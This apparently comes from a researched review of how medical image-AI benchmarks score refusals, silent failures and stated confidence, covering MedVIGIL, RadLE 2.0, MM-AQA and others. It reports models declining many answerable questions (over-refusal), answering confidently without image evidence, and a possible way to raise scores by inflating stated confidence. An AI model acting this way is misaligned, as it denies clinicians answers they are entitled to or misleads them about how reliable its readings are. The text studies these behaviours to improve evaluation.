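- Grounding is meant to measure whether the model uses the relevant part of the image. Let O be accuracy when only that part is visible, and M the share of masked images on which the model declines. Grounding is the average of M and (O − M + 50), with the second term limited to between 0 and 100.

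The composite is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so the lowest score affects it most. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.9 for Capability, 74.8 for Safety and 57.3 for Grounding, so its composite is 3 / (1/79.9 + 1/74.8 + 1/57.3) = 69.2.

| | Original questions correct | Silent-failure rate | Declined on masked images | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent radiologist | 95.3% | 5.8% | 86.5% | 83.3 |
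| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.7% | 22.0% | 41.7% | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.0% | 22.3% | 13.5% | 66.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.0% | 37.2% | 28.1% | 63.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0% | 36.8% | 49.0% | 61.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 57.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 41.3% | 24.0% | 52.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 55.3% | 31.5% | 12.0% | 50.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 43.3% | 43.0% | 7.3% | 44.7 |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 53.0% | 37.0% | 44.1 |
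| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.3% | 49.7% | 42.7% | 42.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.7% | 49.0% | 30.7% | 39.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53.0% | 54.3% | 6.2% | 39.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 49.3% | 50.8% | 23.4% | 38.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.7% | 60.0% | 21.9% | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 31.7% | 51.7% | 39.1% | 31.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.3% | 62.8% | 7.3% | 31.0 |
| Always choosing E (calculated) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The radiologist leads every model by a wide margin on all four measures. The largest gap is on masked images, where Jiang and colleagues compare the radiologist's 86.5% with 41.7% for the "best model". That model is Claude Opus 4.7, which has the best composite score, but GPT-5.5 declined more often on these images, at 49.0%. The gap between the radiologist and the top model on this measure is therefore 37.5 points instead of 44.8.

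The human figures come from one person. The researchers tested the models in April and May 2026 and switched off reasoning modes where they could, so the results are a poor guide to newer models or to the same models with reasoning on.

In Jiang and colleagues' results, silent failures rise steadily with clinical risk for only one model, Kimi K2.6, although the paper reports this trend for most models. The rate is usually low on questions about the type of scan and much higher from the third risk level upward, with no consistent trend after that. GPT-4o's rates, for example, are 14%, 34%, 68%, 76% and 69%.

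### What the composite does with refusals

A model that always chose E would beat the radiologist on false premises and masked images. But its Capability and composite scores would both be zero, so the composite guards against blanket refusal.

The composite is less informative about a model that refuses too often but not always. A needless refusal counts as an ordinary wrong answer, which lowers Capability, or Grounding if most of the image was greyed out. Claude Opus 4.7 missed 21.3% of the original questions, and its composite would be the same whether those misses were all needless refusals or all wrong readings.

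The staged masking experiment gives a rough idea of how common needless refusals were. With the image intact, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 3 of 80 questions (3.8%), GPT-5.5 declined 2 (2.5%) and Gemini 3 Flash declined 1 (1.2%). These counts are small, and the procedure differed from the main test's. The researchers have released every model's chosen letters, so anyone could count how often each of the 16 models chose E on the 1,764 questions that had an answer.

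The composite also ignores the masked images. In the Grounding formula, M appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Unless the limits apply, it cancels:

Grounding = ½ (O − M + 50 + M) = ½ (O + 50).

The limits apply only when O and M differ by more than 50 points, and they don't differ by that much for the radiologist or any of the models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite declined on only 13.5% of masked images, yet it ranks second. If it had declined on all of them, its composite would still be 66.0. The benchmark's largest gap between models and the radiologist therefore has no effect on its headline score. The formula also limits Grounding to 75, so even perfect answers would get a composite of only 90.

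The difference O − M, which the researchers report separately as a measure of visual grounding, can also mislead. Frequent refusal explains a negative value better than their suggestion that the model may be answering from habit instead of from the image. A model that ignored the masking and never declined would have an M of zero and therefore a positive difference. GPT-5.4-nano scored 12.0% when only the relevant region was visible, below the 20% expected from guessing. This would happen if it often chose E because most of the picture was grey.

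### Why one error rate is not enough

Results from two text-only models show that a low silent-failure rate can mean little. Jiang and colleagues gave one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the questions and options without any images. Its silent-failure rate was 37.8%, lower than that of ten of the 16 models that had the images. It got only 1.7% of the original questions right, so it was evidently choosing E most of the time. That was sensible without an image, but it also made the model look good at spotting false premises about images it never received.

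An evaluation therefore needs to measure both the rate of silent failures on questions the image does not support and the rate of false abstentions on questions it does. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports both rates. The researchers paired each question with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same general kind, and a wrong image of a different kind. About half of the ten subject areas were medical, including chest X-rays and pathology.

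The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 500 questions. The first column of numbers covers the blank and wrong images, and the second covers the correct images.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Silent failures | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Trained on generic refusals | 77.3% | 0.4% |
| Trained to decline blank and wrong images | 6.1% | 22.2% |
| Prompted to abstain when appropriate | 7.0% | 38.0% |
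| Prompted to judge first whether the image supports the question | 0.8% | 71.4% |

The last version almost never fails silently, but it also declines most of the questions it should answer. A model that declined every question would have no silent failures and a 100% false abstention rate.

The generic-refusal version has the opposite problem. It was trained on both ordinary and unanswerable questions, but always with a valid image. It seems to have learned which kinds of question to refuse without learning to check the image. For half of the questions, it gave identical replies to the correct image and a wrong one. Yet its accuracy on valid images was 56.8%, up from the original model's 49.0%, so a conventional benchmark would have recorded an improvement.

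Training on blank and wrong images reduced silent failures for all ten models the researchers tried, but the drawbacks varied. They trained InternVL3-8B twice, changing only the random seed. On a separate test of 1,000 questions, one run had 13.5% silent failures and 6.2% false abstentions, while the other had 2.9% silent failures and 44.3% false abstentions. The second run had the lowest silent-failure rate of all the trained models on that test, but its accuracy on valid images fell from 52.9% before training to 35.9%.

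Some of this variation is just a difference in willingness to answer. When the researchers made a trained Qwen model slightly less likely to begin a reply by declining, its false abstentions fell from 29.2% to 10.0%, while its silent failures rose from about 6% to 10.3%. After they adjusted two training runs to have the same false-abstention rate, the runs' silent-failure rates differed by at most 2.7 points, compared with 8.1 before. Confidence scores allow a similar adjustment.

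The silent-failure rates are probably too high overall. GPT-5.5 judged the replies using captions of the images, and in a check against human labels, it put the rate at 39.0%, while people put it at 24.6%.

### MM-AQA and the 65% mark

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, used general images and documents to test whether models answer answerable questions and abstain from unanswerable ones. Their benchmark, MM-AQA, has 1,137 answerable questions and 942 unanswerable ones. They made the unanswerable questions from answerable ones by changing the evidence or the question, for example by covering part of a picture, hiding a page or adding a contradictory caption.

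The tests covered GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, alone and in systems where a second agent checked each answer and could replace it with "I don't know". The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on the document questions. The false-abstention column is calculated from the published abstention rates, and attempted accuracy covers only the answerable questions.

| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Unanswerable, declined | Answerable, declined | Answerable, correct | Attempted accuracy |
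|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 17.0% | 2% | 67.3% | 68% |
| Prompt with consequences for wrong answers | 71.2% | 9% | 64.6% | 71% |
| Same prompt, with a checking agent | 94.3% | 45% | 45.4% | 83% |
| Always declining | 100% | 100% | 0% | Undefined |

The checking agent scores best on unanswerable questions and on accuracy over attempted answers, but it declines almost half of the questions it should answer.

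Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that no system exceeded 65% on both answerable and unanswerable questions, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close. On the documents, with the stricter prompt, it scored 64.6% on answerable questions and 71.2% on unanswerable ones. It would have missed about a third of the answerable questions even without declining any, so most of its shortfall there comes from wrong answers. The stricter prompt lowered its score on answerable questions by less than three points and raised its score on unanswerable ones by 54.

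The models declined some kinds of unanswerable questions much more often than others. In one setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 78.5% of the exam questions that researchers had rewritten to be unanswerable, but only 26.2% of those where they had masked or cropped the image. In MedVIGIL, all 16 models also declined more often on false premises than on masked images. This may be partly because an image with a grey patch still shows plenty that a model can describe.

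The MM-AQA figures may make the models look somewhat better than they are. To remove faulty questions, Madhusudhan and colleagues discarded any that were answered with a justification by both of two models from the same families as the tested ones. This could also have removed some of the unanswerable questions most likely to fool a model.

### The reason given for a refusal

In MedVIGIL, a model replies with a single letter, so a correct E does not show why the model declined. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) sorted written refusals by their stated reason. The researchers asked three small models 900 unanswerable questions about ordinary images. Another model labelled each reply as an attempted answer, a refusal for lack of visual evidence, a refusal on safety grounds or a refusal with no clear reason.

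The table shows the counts for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Added instruction | Answered | Lack of evidence | Safety | No clear reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 588 | 220 | 0 | 92 |
| Decline if evidence is lacking, before the question | 315 | 502 | 0 | 83 |
| Decline if evidence is lacking, after the question | 181 | 641 | 0 | 78 |
| Decline only harmful requests, after the question | 609 | 175 | 22 | 94 |

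Without an added instruction, about 70% of this model's refusals cited the lack of evidence. Under a single refusal rate, the model would also get credit for the other 30%. The safety instruction produced 22 refusals on safety grounds, although the questions were harmless.

Moving the evidence instruction from before the question to after it raised Qwen's refusal rate by 14.9 points but lowered InternVL3-8B's by 8.1. Two evaluators could therefore rank these models differently because they put the same instruction in different places. A model's stated reason for refusing also does not prove that it detected the missing evidence.

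Suresh and colleagues also trained the models to refuse. Some versions then declined more than 95% of the unanswerable questions, but up to a third of a version's replies contained both a refusal and an attempted answer. A program that searches for refusal phrases would count those replies as safe, even though a reader could still act on the answer.

Suresh and colleagues checked for false abstentions by asking the trained models to explain what was in each of 176 images, and none refused. This is a very easy test, because a model can describe any visible image in general terms. The researchers did not measure refusals on specific questions about valid images, the kind that the InternVL3-8B run with 44.3% false abstentions declined.

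## RadLE: giving credit for "I don't know"

MedVIGIL specifies in advance which questions a model should decline. But a difficult scan usually has a correct diagnosis, and a model has to judge whether it is sure enough to give one. The first version of Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), a benchmark from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, came out in September 2025 and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. RadLE 2.0, from July 2026, ranks "I don't know" above a confident wrong diagnosis.

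### The first version

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 difficult cases, each an X-ray, CT or MRI image with a single agreed diagnosis. Four radiologists, four trainees and five AI models each gave one diagnosis per case. The prompt told the models to write only the diagnosis, without "description, explanation, uncertainty statements, or additional text". An exact match earned one point, a partly correct diagnosis earned half a point, and anything else earned nothing.

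The radiologists scored 83% and the trainees 45%. GPT-5 was the best model with 30%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (29%), o3 (23%), Grok-4 (12%) and Claude Opus 4.1 (1%). These scores measure how good each model's best guess was, but not whether the model could flag its weak guesses. A refusal would have earned zero, just like a wrong diagnosis, so Claude's 1% could reflect either or both.

*Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) describes the team's test of Gemini 3.0 Pro two months later, using the same cases and prompt. The model scored 51% in one run through Google's web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the API.

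But the trainees' 45% is probably wrong. Datta and colleagues also report the trainees' accuracy as 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, and the overall average can't be lower than all three. Weighting these figures by the number of cases gives 56%, and the same calculation reproduces the published totals for all five models. If 56% is correct, Gemini 3.0 Pro was roughly level with the trainees.

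### RadLE 2.0 and its three rankings

The CRASH Lab tested 16 models on the 200 cases in RadLE 2.0. Each model rates its confidence in a diagnosis from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the main scoring rule. A correct diagnosis with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case.

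A panel of radiologists scored 988.7 points, about half of the maximum, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Someone who answered every case with full confidence would need about 149 correct diagnoses (75%) to match the radiologists and 138 (69%) to match Fable 5. With 100 right and 100 wrong, that person would score zero.

The CRASH Lab publishes three indices, and a different model leads each one:

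| Index | What it measures | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| RadLE-A, accuracy | Correct diagnoses across all 200 cases | Gemini 3 Pro |
| RadLE-C, confidence-weighted | Points gained for right diagnoses minus points lost for wrong ones, depending on stated confidence | Claude Fable 5 |
| RadLE-H, handover readiness | How reliable the model's own diagnoses are, how many cases it handles itself, and whether it passes uncertain cases to a specialist | Muse Spark 1.1 |

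RadLE-A measures overall accuracy, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong diagnosis. Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists on this index, but on RadLE-C it scored below Fable 5, which puts it at least 230 points behind the radiologists. Since it made nearly as many correct diagnoses as they did, it must have lost more points on wrong ones or been less confident in the right ones. Confident errors are the likelier explanation, because The Decoder reports that several leading commercial models made many of them. Replacing a fully confident wrong diagnosis with "I don't know" adds 10 points, so 23 such errors would account for a gap of 230.

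RadLE-C is also more favorable to declining than RadLE-A, which may matter for Fable 5, a model that refused many questions on other biomedical benchmarks. If Fable 5 declines a case it would have misdiagnosed, it scores no worse on RadLE-A than if it had answered, and it avoids the penalty on RadLE-C.

The handover index depends more on which cases a model declines. To do well, a model has to decline mostly the cases it would get wrong, because if it answers everything it never hands over an uncertain case, and if it declines everything it handles no cases itself. Meta had recently cut the rate of false answers from its Muse Spark 1.1 model by almost half, because the model declined more often. Declining more often would help on RadLE-H but could only lower the model's accuracy on RadLE-A. The Decoder lists what goes into the handover index but gives no formula, so it is unclear how many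 cases a model can decline before its score falls.

Open-weight models and those trained for medicine tried to diagnose nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. The CRASH Lab says several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer gains *a* points, a wrong one loses *b*, and declining scores zero. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*. This is greater than zero when

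*p* > *b*/(*a* + *b*).

Under the break-even rule, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure if a right answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses, as for a fully confident diagnosis in RadLE 2.0. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses three, the threshold is 75%, and if a wrong one loses nine, it is 90%. Ordinary accuracy doesn't penalize wrong answers, so the threshold is zero and a model should always answer.

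The rule assumes that declining loses no points, but in a hospital someone then has to read the scan. If the score deducts *c* points for that work, the threshold falls to (*b* − *c*)/(*a* + *b*). With gains and losses of 10 points and a 2-point penalty for declining, the threshold is 40%.

With a penalty for wrong answers, a model can rank below one that gets fewer questions right. For example, OpenAI's post *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that o4-mini got 24% of SimpleQA questions right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. The table shows their scores per 100 questions, with one point for each right answer.

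| Points lost per wrong answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Declining everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 5.25 | 15.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |

The older model, o4-mini, has two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones, so it scores lower under any penalty above 2/49 of a point (about 0.04) per wrong answer. With a penalty of one point, both models score below zero, so a program that declined every question would score higher than either.

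In other comparisons, the ranking depends on the size of the penalty. In the brain MRI study, for example, GPT-4o left 28% of the slices unanswered. On finding pathology, it ranks last of the three models if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.76 points. Above that, it overtakes Grok, which answered everything but made many more errors. It overtakes Gemini 1.5 Pro only when the penalty reaches about 3.0, where both have negative scores. GPT-4o and Gemini were almost equally accurate on the slices they attempted, so the one that answers more will score higher as long as attempted answers gain points on average.

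A penalty doesn't correct for the large share of normal slices in that study. Always answering "normal" would still beat all three models at any penalty up to about 24 points.

### Does the scoring reward honest confidence?

RadLE 2.0 asks for a confidence level as well as a diagnosis, which gives a model another choice to make. Suppose that at each level a right diagnosis gains *g* points and a wrong one loses the same number. The expected score is then

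*pg* − (1 − *p*)*g* = *g*(2*p* − 1).

If *p* is above 50%, the expected score is positive and grows with *g*, so the model does best by claiming the highest confidence. If *p* is below 50%, it does best by saying "I don't know". The levels in between are never the best choice. For example, if medium confidence is worth 5 points and full confidence 10, a reader who is 75% sure can expect 2.5 points for reporting medium confidence and 5 for exaggerating to full confidence.

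The Decoder describes equal gains and losses only for high confidence, and the CRASH Lab may score the lower levels differently. If the gain equals the loss at every level, a developer could raise a model's score by training it to claim full confidence whenever it is more than 50% sure. Its diagnoses would be no better, and a radiologist could no longer use its stated confidence to decide which ones to check. Radiologists who honestly reported medium confidence in diagnoses that were probably right would also have scored lower than they could have, which would affect the comparison between humans and models.

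To make honesty the best policy, losses have to grow faster than gains as stated confidence rises. Statisticians call a scoring system proper if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. An invented scale with four choices shows how this could work:

| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | Below 50% |
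| Low | +5 | −5 | 50% to 70% |
| Medium | +8 | −12 | 70% to 90% |
| High | +10 | −30 | Above 90% |

A reader who is 80% sure of a diagnosis can expect 3 points for reporting low confidence, 4 for medium and 2 for high. Moving from medium to high gains 2 more points if the diagnosis is right but loses 18 more if it is wrong, so it raises the expected score only if the reader is more than 90% sure.

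### The argument against scoring accuracy alone

RadLE's first version rewards guessing over declining, which Kalai and colleagues criticize. They prove that if declining always scores zero and some answer might be correct, declining is never the best choice, because any chance of a point is better than a certain zero. RadLE's half points for partly correct diagnoses strengthen the incentive to guess.

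They then argue that this affects how models behave, because developers use benchmark scores to choose data, training methods and finished models. A technique that makes a model decline when it is unsure will usually lower its accuracy, so developers have a reason to leave it out.

To illustrate this, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple technique on SimpleQA. A model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table shows the results, with the wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

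| | Right, before | Right, with the check | Wrong, before | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

With the check, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 7 percentage points, but its error rate fell by 30. All four models would score lower with the check on a leaderboard based on accuracy, but higher if a little over half a point were deducted for each wrong answer.

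The experiment shows that accuracy scoring would discourage developers from using this check. It doesn't measure how much leaderboards influence their decisions, and other pressures clearly matter too. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, and Meta made Muse Spark decline more often. Kalai and colleagues themselves note that rates of false answers have fallen substantially since the early models.

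They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. An evaluator can describe the rule as a penalty for errors or as partial credit for declining. A penalty of three points is equivalent to giving "I don't know" 75% of the credit for a right answer, because both set the confidence threshold for answering at 75% and rank the models in the same order. The earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, mistakenly gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as two points. That penalty would set the threshold at 67%, so a model that was 70% sure would score lower on average if it followed the instruction to decline.

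Stating the scoring rule in the prompt changed the models' behaviour without retraining. With a penalty of one point, it raised GPT-5's average score per question from 0.05 to 0.18. But when the stated rule corresponded to a penalty of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough to avoid negative scores.

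RadLE 2.0 tells models that they may say "I don't know", but The Decoder does not mention whether they were also told how many points each type of response earns. If they weren't, each model had to set its own confidence threshold for answering, and some of the differences on RadLE-C may come from that choice. Hiding the scoring rule is closer to ordinary use, an advantage Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. People who upload a scan to a chatbot rarely say how sure it should be before answering.

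### What a penalty assumes about harm

Any penalty for a wrong answer includes a judgement about how bad an error is compared with no answer. If a wrong diagnosis loses as many points as a right one gains, the two cancel out. That may be reasonable when a model confuses two harmless cysts, but few doctors would accept it when a model calls a torn aorta normal. Under the rule that The Decoder describes, both errors would receive the same penalty if the model was equally confident.

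*Why Language Models Hallucinate* says that the ideal penalty might reflect real harm, but calls this impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the users. It recommends stating a threshold openly even if the number is "somewhat arbitrary or even random". Kalai and colleagues likewise write that the 50% threshold set by equal gains and losses is "not uniformly appropriate". An open rule is fair to the models because each can adapt to it, but a hospital can't use it to determine which model would do the least harm to its patients.

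Some medical evaluations try to weight errors by the harm they could cause. The *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* deducts 7 points for completely missing a serious case and 1 point for escalating a benign one. If correctly escalating a serious case carries no penalty, a model should escalate whenever the chance that the case is serious exceeds 1/(1 + 7), or 12.5%. If the penalty for a missed case were 20 points, the threshold would be below 5%. A hospital with long waiting lists might prefer a higher threshold than one with spare specialists, because each needless escalation delays another patient.

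Leaving out the penalty is also a judgement, because ordinary accuracy scores a missed tumour no worse than handing the scan to a radiologist. That is harder to defend than RadLE's scoring, in which a wrong diagnosis loses as much as a right one gains. The CRASH Lab also publishes charts of each model's right diagnoses, wrong diagnoses and "I don't know" answers, broken down by confidence, so a hospital that disagrees with RadLE's penalty can apply another one to the same results.

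## Abstaining by confidence score on clinical image questions

RadLE 2.0 relies on the confidence that a model reports in its own diagnosis. An evaluator can instead have the model answer every question, calculate a confidence score for each answer, and treat the answers that score below a threshold as abstentions. The score might be the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, or the share of repeated runs that gave the same answer.

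In papers from 1957 and 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out how to set such a threshold for character-reading machines. Like the break-even rule for scoring penalties, his rule withholds any answer whose chance of being right is too low to justify the risk of an error. Engineers call this the reject option. In 2010, Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener developed a general theory of the subject under the name selective classification. Their theory describes a system by its coverage and its risk, which is the error rate among the answers it gives, or 100% minus attempted accuracy.

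With this kind of abstention, the withheld answers still exist, so evaluators can mark them too. They don't need accuracy bounds like the wide ones for GPT-4o on the brain MRI slices.

### A curve from ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. The table lists the answers from most to least confident. Each row gives the results if the evaluator releases that answer and all those above it.

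| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Overall accuracy | Attempted accuracy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Right | 10% | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.95 | Right | 20% | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.91 | Right | 30% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.86 | Wrong | 40% | 30% | 75% | 25% |
| 0.80 | Right | 50% | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.74 | Right | 60% | 50% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| 0.66 | Wrong | 70% | 50% | 71.4% | 28.6% |
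| 0.60 | Right | 80% | 60% | 75% | 25% |
| 0.52 | Wrong | 90% | 60% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.45 | Wrong | 100% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage, and a single accuracy over attempted answers corresponds to one point on it. This model's accuracy over attempted answers is 100% with a confidence threshold of 0.9, 83.3% with a threshold of 0.7, and 60% with no threshold, although its underlying answers are the same each time.

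The area under the curve is the average of the ten risks, about 0.189, and lower is better. Withholding answers at random would give an expected risk of 40% at every coverage, and therefore an expected area of 0.40. A perfect confidence score, which would rank all six right answers above the four wrong ones, would give 0.113. The area can't reach zero because the model still makes four errors at full coverage.

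A curve also makes it easier to compare models that abstain at different rates. In the brain MRI study, confidence scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers would have let the researchers withhold the least certain 28% and compare the model with GPT-4o at equal coverage, though the two sets of answers would have covered partly different slices.

### Eight scores and twelve models

How well abstaining by confidence score works depends on whether the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) tested eight ways of scoring confidence on 12 vision-language models. They used 1,680 multiple-choice questions from GMAI-MMBench, a collection built from 284 medical datasets. The questions covered eight image types, including CT, MRI, endoscopy and microscope slides of tissue, with 210 questions for each type.

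Three of the eight methods use the probabilities of the words in the reply. Two measure how often repeated replies agree, two measure how far apart the replies are in meaning, and one combines probabilities with repetition. The researchers collected ten replies for each of up to four orderings of the options.

They did not calculate risk-coverage areas. Their main measure of ranking was AUC, which here measures how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. The ten answers above have an AUC of 83%. The highest AUC in the study was 72%, for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which also had the highest accuracy, at 47%.

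The simplest score, the probability of the chosen option letter, was among the best at ranking answers for 11 of the 12 models, and it needs only one run. But its values were often far too high. For MedGemma-4B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 56 percentage points, consistent with an average confidence of about 93% and an accuracy of 37%. An evaluator can still use such a score by choosing the threshold from past results. Applying Chow's rule directly would release far too many answers, because the rule requires accurate probabilities.

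The confidence scores generally worked worst where the models were least accurate. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right on 69% of MRI questions, and its confidence scores also worked best there. On endoscopy and tissue slides it was right on 34% and 32%, and no method had an AUC much above 60%. Fazla and colleagues calculated the correlation between accuracy and AUC across the eight image types for each of the 96 combinations of model and method, and it was at least 0.5 in 74 of them. But each correlation rests on only eight points, and a few were close to zero or negative.

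Guessing probably explains much of this pattern. The questions have two to five options, so a model with 32% accuracy may have gotten many of its right answers by luck, and no confidence score can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones.

To estimate roughly what these AUCs mean in practice, suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 72%, withholding the less confident half of the answers would raise Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy from 47% to about 63%. On tissue slides, with an AUC of 60%, it would raise accuracy from 32% to only about 38%, so most of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

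### Hiding the correct option

Fazla and colleagues also replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the options is correct", which then became the right answer. A useful confidence score should fall when the true answer is missing. The table shows results for six models, using the probability of the chosen option as the confidence score. The accuracies and AUCs with the original answer hidden were calculated by applying the published changes to the original results. Uncertainty runs from 0 to 100.

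| | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, hidden | AUC, original | AUC, hidden | Change in average uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0% | 31.4% | 72.0% | 60.1% | +2.4 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43.0% | 30.7% | 64.2% | 54.7% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.2% | 9.5% | 63.6% | 48.4% | −1.9 |
| MedGemma-27B | 39.3% | 11.7% | 55.1% | 50.6% | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-4B | 37.2% | 6.4% | 57.8% | 40.6% | +2.1 |
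| Molmo-7B | 33.9% | 1.6% | 49.1% | 17.7% | −28.3 |

Accuracy fell sharply, but average uncertainty hardly changed for most models, and Molmo-7B became much more confident. For eight of the 12 models, the AUC fell below 50%. Those models tended to be less confident when they correctly chose "none" than when they chose a wrong diagnosis, so a confidence threshold would have withheld the right answers first.

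Part of the drop in accuracy may come from models avoiding the "none" option. A model that guesses among the listed diagnoses and never picks "none" would fall from perhaps 30% accuracy to zero with no change in its diagnostic ability, so there would be no reason to expect its uncertainty to rise. The result is more worrying for questions that a model had answered correctly from the image, because removing the right diagnosis should have made it less certain about the remaining ones. The published averages combine both kinds of question.

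### What low confidence can predict

A model's confidence on the original question helps predict which correct answers will change. In a milder version of the test, Fazla and colleagues added the "none" option but kept the correct one, and accuracy fell by at most 6.8 points. In this version, the probability Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave its original answer separated correct answers that became wrong from those that stayed correct with an AUC of 80%, compared with 65% when the correct option was hidden. For GPT-4.1-Mini, the AUCs were 77% and 63%.

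The researchers consider this useful for finding fragile answers but too weak for predicting individual failures. Their counts also don't match the test's 1,680 questions. They sorted each model's questions by whether the answer changed, and with the "none" option added, the groups total 1,184 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 2,700 for Molmo-7B. About 8% of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's replies were refusals or gibberish with no answer the researchers could extract, and it is unclear from the totals how they counted these.

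Low confidence also predicts that an answer will change when the image does. In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma-27B yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then swapped in an X-ray from another examination, usually of the same patient. Without the radiologist's report in the prompt, the model changed 37.9% of the answers in its least confident quarter and 4.3% in its most confident quarter. With the report, the figures were 15.1% and 0.15%.

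Some of that difference is to be expected, because a narrow preference for "yes" is easier to overturn than a wide one. But it means that a confidence threshold keeps the answers that depend least on the image. When the researchers rewrote the relevant sentences of the report to state the opposite finding, MedGemma-27B's answers matched the original label only 4.3% of the time. A confident answer may therefore come from an outdated or mistaken report, and a threshold would let it through.

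### Answer probability against a trained probe

Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues calculated risk-coverage areas and compared the model's answer probability with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity at one layer. Training a probe takes extra work and access to the model's internals, so the probe would need to rank answers better than the answer probability does to be worthwhile.

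The probe ranked them worse than the answer probability did. On the main set of patients, the area was 0.374 for the answer probability and 0.490 for the probe. On 650 new patients, the areas were 0.346 and 0.414. The comparison does not include random withholding, so it does not show whether using the probe was better than withholding answers at random.

The probe's area improved on the new patients even though its AUC fell from 79% to 46%, slightly worse than chance. This is probably because the area also depends on how many answers are wrong to begin with. Areas are therefore comparable only if they come from the same questions and model answers, so they work well for choosing between confidence scores but poorly for ranking models from different studies.

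MedGemma-27B was also allowed to answer "Uncertain". It never did so across 3,199 X-rays without a report. With the report, it chose "Uncertain" for 1.5% of cases, and swapping the image left that rate essentially unchanged. Relying on the model's own abstentions would have given a coverage of at least 98.5%, whereas an evaluator with its answer probabilities could choose any coverage.

### What an abstain option gives up

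Other models often choose an abstain option. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) added this option to text-only medical exam questions but left the correct answers unchanged, so abstaining counted as an error. The table shows results on 705 MedQA questions with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| | Accuracy without the option | Abstained | Overall accuracy with the option | Attempted accuracy with the option | Abstained questions otherwise right (estimate) |
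|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 60.0% | 27.2% | 68.1% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shown four examples | 51.9% | 17.4% | 45.5% | 55.2% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.8% | 15.2% | 45.8% | 54.0% | 46% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.1% | 42.3% | 16.3% | 28.3% | 23% |

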